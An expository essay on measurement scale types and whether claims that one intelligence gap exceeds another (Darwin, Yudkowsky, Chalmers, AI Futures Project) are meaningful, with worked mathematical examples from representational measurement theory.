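# Scale Types in Measurement and the Comparison of Intelligence Gaps

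## What a claim about the size of an intelligence gap says

Measurement theory studies how numbers represent properties of things, and which conclusions drawn from the numbers hold for the things themselves. Much of it concerns when it makes sense to compare two differences. It makes sense for temperature, where a thermometer can be used to check whether Monday's rise was larger than Tuesday's. It is much less clear whether it makes sense for intelligence, yet people often make such comparisons, especially to convey how far a future machine might exceed its makers. A *gap comparison* is a claim that the difference between two minds is larger than, equal to or smaller than the difference between two others.

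### Gap claims since Darwin

People compared intelligence gaps long before computers existed. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin answered the objection that the human mind is too far above the minds of animals for humans to share their ancestry. He wrote that there is "a much wider interval in mental power" between a lamprey and one of the higher apes than between an ape and a man, and that numberless gradations fill the wider interval. If small steps could cross the wider interval, they could presumably cross the narrower one. Darwin had no measure of mental power. He presented the comparison as something his readers must admit, and soon afterward noted that no classification of the mental powers was universally accepted.

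In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, describes a drawing of a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, and a long empty stretch to the right. He holds that the distance from the idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from the chimpanzee to the idiot. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Both men accepted that Einstein was cleverer than the village idiot and disagreed only about the spacing.

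Yudkowsky bases his spacing on distance "in the space of brain designs". Einstein and the idiot are close together in that space because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. But a small change in a design can make a large change in what the thing does, as when one cracked valve makes an engine run badly. So Hofstadter could have accepted all the anatomical claims without changing where he placed Einstein.

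In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence by comparing two gaps. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests more loosely that a superintelligent machine might be clever in the way an average person is clever compared with a beetle or a worm, rather than in the way a genius is clever compared with an average person.

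Forecasters now build such definitions into their models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI systems will reach a series of milestones. It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that outperforms every human expert at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a margin "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". This definition puts a number on the comparison by requiring one gap to be double the other.

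Other claims multiply intelligence itself. In a scenario of runaway self-improvement, Chalmers imagines a machine that builds a successor twice as fast as itself and "10% more intelligent". Anyone with a clock can check the claim about speed, but there is no comparable instrument for checking the claim about intelligence. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that most advocates of that hypothesis imagine a machine several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. He quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum target at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or 100 to 1,000 times that level. Thorstad gives Chalmers's comparison with the mouse as a further example, although Chalmers's definition contains no multiple. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, but they are true under different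 conditions.

### Three commitments

Anyone who asserts that a machine will stand as far above Einstein as Einstein stands above a mouse is committed to three things.

1. There is one attribute that the machine, Einstein and the mouse all have in some degree. *Attribute* here means the property itself, as distinct from any numbers that people assign to it.
2. Minds have an order on that attribute, so that of any two, one has more of it or they have the same amount.
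3. The differences between minds have an order too, so that one difference is larger than another or they are equal.

A person can accept the single attribute and the order but still reject the comparison of differences. A wine judge takes roughly this position if she ranks six bottles but declines to say whether the best beats the second by more than the second beats the third. A person can also reject the single scale itself. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the term "linear model" for the view that all intelligent beings fit, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more, and opposes this view with a nonlinear model.

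Chalmers writes that his argument depends on intelligence existing and being comparable between systems, since otherwise AI+ and AI++ make no sense. He then adopts the "simplifying assumption" of a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, and later avoids this assumption by restating the argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming ability. Thorstad has some sympathy with doubts about general intelligence, but he grants the concept for the sake of argument because he wants to attack the assumptions about growth, so the measure goes unchallenged largely because neither writer needs to dispute it.

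The definition of AI++ relies on the assumption more than the definition of AI+ does. AI+ requires only an attribute and an order, while AI++ also requires comparing differences. The AI Futures Project defines a similar pair of milestones. The one before superintelligence is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and defining it requires only an order within each task.

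### Scale types

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published a classification of scales that students of statistics still learn. It sorts scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without making the scale a worse record of the attribute. Such a change is called an *admissible transformation*. The more of these a scale allows, the less information its numbers give about the attribute.

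| Scale | Admissible transformations | What survives all of them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one exchange of labels | sameness and difference | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | order, and the relative sizes of differences | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | all of these, and ratios of the values | temperature in kelvin |

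Mineral hardness shows how little information an ordinal scale contains. On the scale that Friedrich Mohs devised, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches it. Talc is 1, gypsum 2, corundum 9 and diamond 10. Squaring every number on the scale changes these four to 1, 4, 81 and 100, and the squares predict every scratch just as well. On Mohs's numbers, diamond exceeds corundum by 1, the same amount by which gypsum exceeds talc. On the squares, the two differences are 19 and 3, and scratch tests give no reason to prefer either set of numbers.

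Celsius allows much less freedom. Its zero, the freezing point of water, and the size of its degree are both conventions. Another scale may use a different zero and a different degree, as the Fahrenheit scale does, but it may not stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which is not a convention, so only the size of its unit can be chosen. Since both Celsius and kelvin measure temperature, an attribute's scale type is not permanently fixed. Physicists could measure temperature on a stronger scale once they had learned more about it.

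Measurement theorists call a statement *meaningful* if its truth value is the same under every admissible transformation of the scale. This technical sense does not depend on whether people understand the statement, and a meaningful statement may be false.

Take the claim that the step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half the step from 100 to 120. The steps are 10 and 20 degrees, so the claim is true. In Fahrenheit the four temperatures are 68, 86, 212 and 248. The steps are 18 and 36 degrees, and the first is still half the second. Someone who claimed that the two steps were equal would be wrong on both thermometers. The conversion explains why:

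F = 1.8C + 32, so F₂ − F₁ = 1.8(C₂ − C₁).

The 32 drops out when one subtracts, and the 1.8 multiplies every step alike, so no comparison between steps can change.

A claim that one temperature is "twice as hot" as another does not carry over from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Twenty degrees Celsius is numerically twice ten degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The 32 added in converting to Fahrenheit cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another, but not when one is divided by the other. In kelvin the temperatures are 293.15 and 283.15, a ratio of about 1.04. This ratio stays the same under every admissible change to the kelvin scale, because a new unit multiplies both numbers by the same factor.

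### Which scale each claim about minds needs

An ordinal scale of intelligence is enough for AI+. Chalmers's AI++ requires at least a ranking of differences, because a comparison like his has no fixed truth value on a scale that carries only order, as a short proof shows. The AI Futures Project's "double the gap" requires still more, because it is about the ratio of two differences, like the statement about the 10-degree and 20-degree steps. An interval scale is enough for such ratios.

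Saying that someone is "10% more intelligent" requires a ratio scale, and IQ is not one. By convention, the average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. A score of 110 is therefore 10% above average. Psychologists also report scores on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, where the same person scores 56.7, or 13% above average. A third common scale has an average of zero, so no percentage can be calculated. Even if IQ points were equal steps of intelligence, which is a large assumption, the percentage would still depend on where the test's makers arbitrarily put the average.

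The same goes for growth rates. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where going from 1 to 2 units is the same as going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 4. He calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise by three orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is right, but it presupposes a level of zero intelligence from which to count, which he grants his opponents for the sake of argument.

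The phrase "as far beyond" is also ambiguous, because distance can mean a difference or a ratio. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. Chalmers's AI++ then scores at least 199 if distance means difference, and at least 10,000 if it means ratio. Scott Alexander ran into this problem with real numbers in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. As a rough stand-in for intelligence, he used the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human as a ratio (5 against 3), but smaller as a difference (2 against 5). Alexander wrote that he did not know which way to think about it.

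Both of his calculations are correct about the quotient, but they lead to different conclusions about intelligence. Comparing differences in the quotient assumes that equal steps in the quotient are equal steps in intelligence. Comparing ratios assumes this of the quotient's logarithm instead, since equal ratios of the quotient are equal differences in its logarithm. Knowing the exact size of every brain would not show which assumption is right.

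Chalmers recognizes that his own argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. He writes δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and calls one system significantly more intelligent than another if they differ by at least δ. The argument requires each generation of machines to build a significantly more intelligent one. If the creator scores 1 and its successors score 2, 3, 4 and so on, δ is 1 and every step meets the requirement. If we replace each score with its natural logarithm, the first step, and therefore δ, becomes 0.69. The second step is only 0.41, so the second machine no longer counts as significantly more intelligent than the first, although the machines themselves haven't changed.

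Chalmers concedes that any measure on which the argument succeeds can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. This makes the argument depend heavily on intuition, and Hofstadter and Yudkowsky had opposite intuitions about where to put Einstein. Chalmers also suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as some multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough. But this version of the argument needs a scale with a true zero, while the version based on differences did not.

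The AI Futures Project instead fixes the spacing by stipulation. A footnote on its milestone for a superintelligent AI researcher describes the procedure, which its general definition of superintelligence also uses. One imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the relevant human population, for instance from parallel Earths, and finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them. One then converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median, as if ability were normally distributed. The AI qualifies when it is twice as far above the top human as the top human is above the median, which puts it three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top human.

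This makes the claim definite, but a percentile only ranks people, and the distances between them come entirely from the bell curve. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, about 3.09 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be three times as far above it, at 9.27, a level that about one person in a hundred billion billion would reach. A logistic curve looks much the same in the middle but has fatter tails. If distance is measured on that curve instead, the AI must reach a level that about one person in a billion would reach.

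## What the mathematics requires before two gaps can be compared

The normal curve and the logistic curve rank the same researchers in the same order, but they put the AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence at very different levels. Other curves raise the same problem, because if we know only the order of three minds, the gaps between them can have any relative size.

### Order leaves the gaps free

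Take a chimpanzee, a human and a machine with scores c, h and s, where c < h < s, and pick any positive number r. Some strictly increasing function makes the upper gap, from human to machine, exactly r times the lower gap, from chimpanzee to human. To build one, leave every score up to h alone and multiply all distances above h by a constant k:

f(x) = x when x ≤ h

f(x) = h + k(x − h) when x > h, where k = r(h − c)/(s − h)

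Since k is positive, f preserves the order of the scores. The lower gap stays at h − c. The upper gap becomes k(s − h), which equals r(h − c), so it is r times the lower gap.

Suppose the chimpanzee scores 1, the human 4 and the machine 10, so that the lower gap is 3 and the upper gap is 6. Multiplying the upper gap by k = 500 moves the machine to 3,004 and makes the upper gap a thousand times the lower. Multiplying it by k = 0.005 instead moves the machine to 4.03 and makes the upper gap a hundredth of the lower. In both cases the machine still ranks above the human, and the human above the chimpanzee.

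This function has a suspicious kink exactly at the human score, and a reader might hope that smoother functions would behave better. They don't.

| Change of numbers | Chimpanzee | Human | Machine | Lower gap | Upper gap | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| square | 1 | 16 | 100 | 15 | 84 | 5.6 |
| square root | 1 | 2 | 3.16 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| cube root | 1 | 1.59 | 2.15 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
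| natural logarithm | 0 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| −1/x | −1 | −0.25 | −0.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

Taking square roots makes the upper gap larger than the lower, and taking cube roots makes it smaller. Among the powers x^k, the lower gap is still larger at k = 0.36 (0.647 against 0.644), but the upper gap is larger at k = 0.37 (0.674 against 0.670). Someone who can only rank minds can have no reason to prefer one of these exponents to the other. As k grows, the ratio of the upper gap to the lower grows without limit. For negative k, using −x^k preserves the order, and the ratio approaches zero as k decreases. With the logarithm at k = 0, this family of smooth curves produces every positive ratio r.

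Luce and Narens (1981) call ordinal scales far too weak to be useful for measurement, and their example is the derivative, or rate of change. A claim that something is speeding up also compares gaps. If a machine scores 1, 4 and 10 in three successive years, its score rises by 3 and then by 6, so progress seems to be speeding up, but the logarithm of its score rises by 1.39 and then by 0.92, so progress seems to be slowing down.

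### What order does settle

Some gap claims do follow from order. The gap between machine and chimpanzee contains the whole gap between human and chimpanzee and something more besides, so it is larger on every ordinal scale:

f(s) − f(c) = [f(s) − f(h)] + [f(h) − f(c)] > f(h) − f(c)

With scores of 1, 4 and 10, the gap from 1 to 10 is 9 and the gap from 1 to 4 is 3. After taking natural logarithms, the gaps are 2.30 and 1.39. The larger gap stays larger, but the ratio between them depends on the numbers assigned to the scores and could be anything above 1.

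Order alone determines which of two gaps is larger only when one gap contains the other. When minds are ranked by intelligence, the steps between neighbours can have any positive sizes without changing the order, and every gap is a sum of these steps. A gap that includes all the steps of another and at least one more must therefore be larger. If each gap includes a step that the other lacks, either gap can be made the larger one by sufficiently increasing a step that only it includes.

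On Yudkowsky's line of minds, a superintelligence is further above the village idiot than Einstein is. This follows from order alone, so Hofstadter could have agreed without changing where he placed Einstein. Order doesn't determine whether the gap from the idiot to the superintelligence is larger than the gap from the chimpanzee to Einstein. Both include the stretch from the idiot to Einstein, which cancels, leaving the gap from Einstein to the superintelligence to be compared with the gap from the chimpanzee to the idiot. Order also doesn't settle Darwin's comparison of lamprey, ape and man or Chalmers's of mouse, human and machine, because the two gaps in each comparison meet at a single point.

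Averages of groups follow a similar rule. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) compares two groups of minerals, one with hardness levels of 2, 3 and 4 and the other with 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. If we replace each level x by 2 to the power x, the first group averages 9.33 and the second 8. If we take logarithms instead, the second group has the higher average. One group's average exceeds another's on every ordinal scale only if the share of its members at or below each level is no greater than the other group's share, and is smaller at some level. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. So when a test only ranks people, a higher average score is not enough to show that one population has more of an attribute on average.

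### Ranking the differences

To compare gaps that don't contain one another, one has to begin with observations about gaps. Write

ab ≽ cd

for "a exceeds b by at least as much as c exceeds d". The relation takes four places, although the same mind may fill two of them, as in "the machine exceeds the human by at least as much as the human exceeds the chimpanzee". Write ab ~ cd when the relation holds both ways round, and ab ≻ cd when it holds in this direction only. The order of the minds themselves comes free: a outranks b, or a > b, when ab ≻ aa, that is, when a exceeds b by more than a exceeds itself.

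Representational measurement theory treats measurement as a map from observable relations among things to relations among numbers. The relation must meet certain conditions before numbers can represent it. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives seven axioms, written in terms of "at most as much". They are restated below in terms of "at least as much".

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
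|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | if ab ≽ cd and cd ≽ ef, then ab ≽ ef | the ranking of gaps is consistent |
| Completeness | ab ≽ cd or cd ≽ ab | every two gaps have a ranking |
| Exchange | if ab ≽ cd, then ac ≽ bd | the comparison survives a swap of the two middle minds |
| Reversal | if ab ≽ cd, then dc ≽ ba | turning both gaps upside down reverses the comparison |
| Midpoints | for all a and b there is an m with am ~ mb | some mind lies halfway between any two |
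| Continuity | if a > b and ab ≻ cd, there is an e with a > e > b and ae ≽ cd | a larger gap can shrink a little and still be at least as large |
| Archimedean axiom | if a > b and cd ≽ ab, finitely many equal steps, none larger than ab, lead from d to c | no gap is infinitely larger than another |

The exchange axiom is the one that people's intuitions are most likely to violate. Under this axiom, anyone who thinks that Einstein exceeds the village idiot by at least as much as a chimpanzee exceeds a mouse must also think that Einstein exceeds the chimpanzee by at least as much as the idiot exceeds the mouse. People could easily accept the first judgment and reject the second, in which case no assignment of numbers would reproduce their judgments.

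Exchange and transitivity also imply that if each of two adjoining gaps is at least as large as its counterpart, so is the gap they make together. Suppose ab ≽ a′b′ and bc ≽ b′c′. Exchange gives aa′ ≽ bb′ and bb′ ≽ cc′, so aa′ ≽ cc′ by transitivity. Applying exchange again gives ac ≽ a′c′. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, take this property of adjoining gaps as a key axiom in its own right because it lets one treat gaps like rods laid end to end.

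If a set of minds satisfies all seven axioms, then there is a function φ that gives each mind a number in such a way that

ab ≽ cd if and only if φ(a) − φ(b) ≥ φ(c) − φ(d).

Any other function ψ that satisfies the same condition has the form ψ = αφ + β for some positive α and some β. The existence of φ is the representation theorem, and this limit on the alternatives is the uniqueness theorem. Together they yield an interval scale.

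These axioms make it possible to build a ruler. We choose two minds and assign them the numbers 0 and 1. The midpoint axiom supplies a mind halfway between them, which must get ½, then minds at ¼ and ¾, and so on, until the marks are as close together as we like. Each remaining mind falls between two marks, however closely they are spaced, and this determines its number. Outside the original pair, the Archimedean axiom guarantees that finitely many small equal steps reach any mind, so none is infinitely far away. The only free choices are which minds get 0 and 1, which set the scale's zero and unit.

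Logarithms are no longer an admissible transformation once equal gaps can be observed. Suppose a fourth mind is found to lie halfway between the human at 4 and the machine at 10, so it must score 7. Taking logarithms would make the gaps on either side of it 0.56 and 0.36, which contradicts the observation that they are equal. Every other nonlinear function is ruled out for the same reason.

Suppes and Zinnes also prove that no further axiom about this relation could improve the result to a ratio scale. A shift of the zero, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, cancels out of every difference, so a ranking of differences cannot identify a true zero. Even a complete and accurate ranking of all gaps between all minds would therefore not make "10% more intelligent" meaningful.

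The midpoint axiom requires an infinite set of minds, but very few minds exist between the chimpanzee and the human. For finite sets, Suppes and Zinnes keep transitivity, completeness, exchange and reversal, and replace the other three axioms with one: neighbours in the order are all equally far apart. This also gives an interval scale. The set need not include everything of interest, because it can serve as a standard, like a chemist's set of weights. One finds the two members between which a new object falls, and adds more closely spaced members if that is too rough. In a set with steps of 3, the chimpanzee at 1 would be one step below the human at 4, and the machine would be two steps above the human.

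Problems of unique finite difference measurement lie between these cases. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) deals with how many equalities between differences are needed to fix the sizes of all the steps between finitely many ordered objects. If three minds score 1, 4 and 10, the gaps among them are 3, 6 and 9. No two of these gaps are equal, so equalities alone can't establish that the upper gap is double the lower. Adding a fourth mind at 7 creates three equal steps, one in the lower gap and two in the upper, which establishes the ratio.

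### Where a ranking of gaps between minds might come from

So far the relation ≽ is only a symbol. Suppes and Zinnes list several kinds of observation that could give it empirical meaning, mostly for preferences. For example, if someone who owns a and c won't pay more to replace a with b than to replace c with d, the first improvement is worth no more to them than the second. One can also ask people to choose between pairs of things or between gambles.

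An employer could rank gaps between minds by such payments. But the scale would measure what minds are worth to that employer, which may not match their intelligence. For example, a firm one small insight away from a valuable patent would pay much more for a slightly cleverer engineer.

Another option is to ask people directly. Listeners can judge which of two differences in pitch is larger, and people can be asked to compare differences in intelligence in the same way. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky gave different answers. Each man's judgments might still satisfy every axiom, but the result would be two interval scales, one for each man's impressions. Judgments of similarity work for colour chips but suit minds less well, because a crow and an octopus may be very unlike without either being more intelligent. Similarity also has no direction, and Luce and Suppes note that the axioms become considerably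 more complex when only the size of a difference counts and not its sign.

Frequencies are more promising. When people waver between two options, differences can be ranked by how often they choose one over the other, with more lopsided choices indicating a larger difference. For minds, the natural counterpart is how often one beats another at some task. If A beats B in 80% of contests and C beats D in 70%, then A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D. This ranking requires no assumption about the curve that connects skill with winning, because it uses only the order of the percentages. The axioms also have testable consequences. By exchange, for example, A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. If a long series of contests came out otherwise, the percentages would not represent gaps on any scale.

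Comparing gaps by win rates fails when the minds are too far apart. Humans would beat chimpanzees at chess every time, and a good chess program beats humans every time. Both win rates are 100%, but that doesn't show that the gaps are equal. To compare them, one would have to fill each gap with intermediate players who sometimes lose to their neighbours, and count the steps. Gustav Fechner tried something like this for the senses in 1860, when he measured the distance between two sensations by the number of just noticeable differences between them. As Luce and Suppes point out, he assumed these small steps were equal without establishing any observable property that would justify this. Anyone who counted steps of equal winning chances from chimpanzee to human to machine would have to justify treating those steps as equal, and would then have a scale only of chess skill.

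Ordinary ability tests don't by themselves supply a ranking of gaps. Testers count correct answers and then fit the counts to a normal distribution for people of a given age. Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their survey because it offers no axioms. Without axioms, nothing connects a ten-point difference with an observed relation between minds. Conjoint measurement is an attempt to derive a ranking of gaps from the order of the joint effects of ability and item difficulty.

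### The least that suffices

An ordered metric scale is enough to determine whether one gap is larger than another. This type of scale, described by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, ranks objects and the differences between them. It is weaker than an interval scale because it does not assign sizes to those differences. No weaker scale can settle gap comparisons in general, because each comparison is part of the ranking of differences.

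Suppose an ordered metric scale ranks chimpanzee, human and machine from lowest to highest, with a larger gap between human and machine than between chimpanzee and human. Scores of 1, 4 and 10 fit this scale, but so do 1, 4 and 7.1, or 1, 4 and 1,000.

With more minds in the ranking, though, the order of the differences begins to constrain their relative sizes. Suppose some mind exceeds the human by at least as much as the human exceeds the chimpanzee, and the machine exceeds that mind by at least as much again. Then the gap between machine and human is at least twice the gap between human and chimpanzee, even though nobody has measured either. Adding more minds narrows the possible ratios. The representation theorem can derive an interval scale from a ranking of differences alone because its axioms require enough intermediate minds to leave only one possible set of ratios.

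Ranking the steps between neighbouring minds is not enough to compare every pair of differences. If four minds are ordered by intelligence, the lowest step may be known to be the largest and the highest step the smallest, but that doesn't reveal whether the lowest step is larger than the other two together. Steps of 5, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do steps of 5, 4 and 3, but the lowest step exceeds the sum of the other two only in the first case.

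Suppes and Zinnes report a 1958 proof, by Dana Scott and Suppes, that transitivity, completeness, exchange and reversal don't guarantee that suitable numbers exist for finite rankings of this kind. Scott and Suppes also proved that no simple finite list of axioms would guarantee it.

In practice, one can test judgments about gaps without a checklist. If s, h and c are the scores of the machine, the human and the chimpanzee, the judgment that the machine exceeds the human by more than the human exceeds the chimpanzee is the inequality s − 2h + c > 0. Every other judgment about gaps also becomes a linear inequality, and a computer can determine whether any set of scores satisfies them all. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes such systems of inequalities as a part of measurement theory that does not need representation theorems. If the inequalities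 have no solution, the judgments contradict one another, whatever the person who made them takes intelligence to be.

### Between ordinal and interval

Stevens's classification has no level between ordinal and interval scales, but people often have knowledge that falls between the two. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, quotes the statisticians Robert Abelson and John Tukey as saying that someone who lacks a proper metric usually still knows more than the rank order. Larroulet Philippi argues that the theory should include this knowledge.

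One of his examples, which he calls "ordinal*", is a scale whose admissible transformations are the increasing functions that never get steeper, such as the square root and the logarithm. These functions can shrink an upper gap relative to a lower one but never enlarge it, so the scale can establish that an upper gap is smaller but not that it is larger. If the scores are 1, 4 and 6, the upper gap is smaller than the lower and remains smaller under every admissible transformation. With scores of 1, 4 and 10, the upper gap is larger, but taking logarithms makes it smaller. Someone who knew instead that the true attribute rises ever more steeply with the score could conclude that, for 1, 4 and 10, the upper gap is at least double the lower.

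Suppose instead that a researcher knows every one-point interval on the scale is less than three times as large as any other. This rules out the logarithm for our three minds, since the step from 1 to 2 would then be 6.6 times the step from 9 to 10. But the lower gap could still be larger than the upper one. If every point below the human score is worth 2.5 and every point above it is worth 1, the lower gap is 7.5 and the upper gap is 6. Because the upper gap contains 6 points and the lower gap 3, the upper gap must be more than two-thirds as large as the lower and less than six times as large. Had the machine scored 13 or more, the upper gap would contain at least three times as many points as the lower, and no admissible change of scale could make it the smaller of the two. Partial knowledge can therefore settle which gap is larger if one contains enough more points than the other.

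Even the Mohs hardness scale, the textbook example of an ordinal scale, may belong in this middle region. According to Larroulet Philippi, Friedrich Mohs thought that its steps were not very unequal, except for the last one, from corundum to diamond, and later work largely confirmed both points. Scratch tests alone could not have shown this, but mineralogists have other evidence about hardness.

Rizza replies that measurement theory never forbade such scales, and he raises a technical difficulty about ordinal*. Its admissible transformations include the square root but not its inverse, squaring. Yet an admissible transformation is supposed to turn one set of numbers into an equally good one, so its inverse should be admissible too.

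He also explains why there are so few scale types. Theodore Alper and Louis Narens showed that, under certain assumptions, a scale on which one can map any point to any other has either at most two free choices, in effect a zero and a unit, or infinitely many. They assumed, among other things, that the attribute forms a continuum, like the real number line, and that every admissible transformation can be undone. If the rational numbers replace the continuum, for instance, many more types become possible.

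Rizza's difficulty is less serious for gap claims than it looks. Larroulet Philippi is describing what a researcher knows about one set of scores, and that knowledge may rule out the inverse of a transformation without ruling out the transformation itself. A gap claim is secure if it is true under every transformation the researcher cannot exclude, whether or not those transformations form a group.

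It is harder to say how much partial knowledge anyone has about minds. Larroulet Philippi thinks that researchers are almost never completely ignorant of the intervals on their scales, because they build the scales from background knowledge and experiments. That is plausible for minerals and perhaps for schoolchildren. Researchers have much less experience to draw on for a scale that runs from chimpanzees to machines beyond any human, and almost none for its upper part.

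### Differences, ratios and two ways to join a rod

Even a ratio scale doesn't remove the ambiguity between differences and ratios that puzzled Scott Alexander. Suppose a chimpanzee scores 1, a human 4 and a machine 10 on such a scale. The gap between the machine and the human is larger than the gap between the human and the chimpanzee if we compare differences (6 versus 3), but smaller if we compare ratios (2.5 versus 4). Both comparisons are true, and both are meaningful in the technical sense because changing the unit affects neither.

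Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) give an even smaller example, in which 7/5 is less than 2/1 but 7 − 5 is more than 2 − 1. They needed it to test the psychologist Warren Torgerson's suggestion that people perceive a single relation between two stimuli, whether an experimenter asks them for a difference or for a ratio. If people judge two relations, they should sometimes rank pairs of stimuli one way when asked how much greater one stimulus is than the other, and the opposite way when asked how many times greater it is.

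Even length, which is about as simple to measure as any attribute, has this ambiguity. Hand describes an unusual way to combine two rods by joining them at a right angle and measuring the distance between their free ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, rods of length 3 and 4 then combine to make 5. Under this procedure, the squares of the ordinary lengths add up, and we could describe space perfectly well with a ruler marked in squared lengths.

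Now take rods of length 1, 6 and 10, and ask which gap is larger. If we join rods end to end, we must add a rod of 5 to the rod of 1 to match the rod of 6, and a rod of 4 to the rod of 6 to match the rod of 10, so the first gap is larger. If we join them at right angles, we must add a rod of about 5.9 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the second gap is larger. The answer depends on how we join the rods, even though everybody agrees about their lengths. People don't notice this choice with rods because there is a usual way to join them, but there is none for minds.

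Physical units don't remove the ambiguity either, even when they are ratio scales, as speed and duration are. Suppose the three minds solve 1, 4 and 10 problems an hour. In problems per hour, the upper gap is twice the lower. But the same minds take 60, 15 and 6 minutes per problem, so in minutes the lower gap is five times the upper, 45 against 9.

Hand discusses how one group can travel faster on average than another and yet take longer on average. He sees no paradox, because speed and duration are different attributes with different relations among their values. If a researcher expects the two analyses to agree, he says, she must be studying a third attribute that lies behind both speed and duration. Since these two are related only by reversed order, each can be only an ordinal indicator of that third attribute. Someone who times problem-solving to measure intelligence is in the same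 position.

### Does the rule bind?

Not everyone accepts that scale types should restrict what people do with numbers. The most famous objection, Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, is a humorous story about a Professor X. He teaches his students never to average test scores, because the scores are only ordinal, but he averages them himself behind a locked door. Guilt leads to a breakdown, and he retires. His university then lets him sell football players' shirt numbers from a vending machine stocked with 100 quadrillion two-digit cloth numbers.

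The freshman team soon complains that its numbers are too low and that the sophomores are laughing. The professor consults a statistician, who averages the entire stock of numbers and finds a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3, which is 4 lower. He divides 4 by 16, multiplies by the square root of 1,600, and gets 10. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a random sample will produce a value that extreme less than once in a hundred times, so he concludes that somebody has probably tampered with the machine. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added because they aren't even ordinal. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers represent.

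His arithmetic is right and his conclusion is sensible, but it is a conclusion about a vending machine. This point is central to Zand Scholten and Borsboom's (2009) reply, *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. The numbers on the shirts serve to tell players apart, and any exchange of labels is harmless for that purpose. The freshmen's complaint, however, is about the machine's bias toward low numbers.

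They also show that this bias has the structure of an interval scale. Drawing alternately from two machines produces a combination whose mean lies halfway between the two machines' means. The statistician's test fits the property he was asking about, so Stevens's rule permits it. They challenge critics to find a case in which averaging labels leads to a sensible conclusion about what the labels distinguish. Lord conceded in 1954 that someone who wants a scale-independent conclusion about a merely ordinal property should use methods that depend only on order.

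For claims about gaps, the reply seems to me decisive on the main point. Anyone can subtract 4 from 10 and 1 from 4 and find that 6 is more than 3. But that the machine exceeds the human by more than the human exceeds the chimpanzee is a claim about the minds, and the subtraction supports it only if equal differences in score stand for equal differences in intelligence.

Following earlier writers, Hand applies the test of meaningfulness to statements rather than calculations, so people may compute whatever statistics they like. He also distinguishes several theories of measurement. In the representational theory, numbers stand for relations among things, and anything that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers is worthless. In the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines the attribute, so there is no independent attribute that the numbers could misrepresent.

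He illustrates the contrast with ten rocks, ranked by which scratches which and numbered from 1 to 10. A new rock gets the number of the softest reference rock that scratches it. For a representationalist, the average hardness of a pile of rocks makes no sense on this scale, because the numbers represent only order. An operationalist can still take the average, since other people with the same ten reference rocks will get the same result and may find that it predicts something.

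An operationalist can likewise say that a machine's lead over humans is twice the human lead over chimpanzees, provided she names the test. Anyone can then check whether her claim is true. But someone who takes the logarithm of the scores has, in Hand's account, adopted a different procedure and so defined a different attribute. When he finds that the machine's lead is the smaller gap, he doesn't contradict her. Neither claim is about intelligence as something independent of the procedure used to measure it.

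Sometimes a gap claim is only meant to predict a practical outcome, such as how much code a machine will write or how many patients it will diagnose correctly. That purpose can determine the scale without a theory of intelligence. Hand gives an example from farming, a warning he traces to the statistician Frank Yates against comparing diets for calves by the logarithm of the calves' weight, because farmers are paid by the kilogram.

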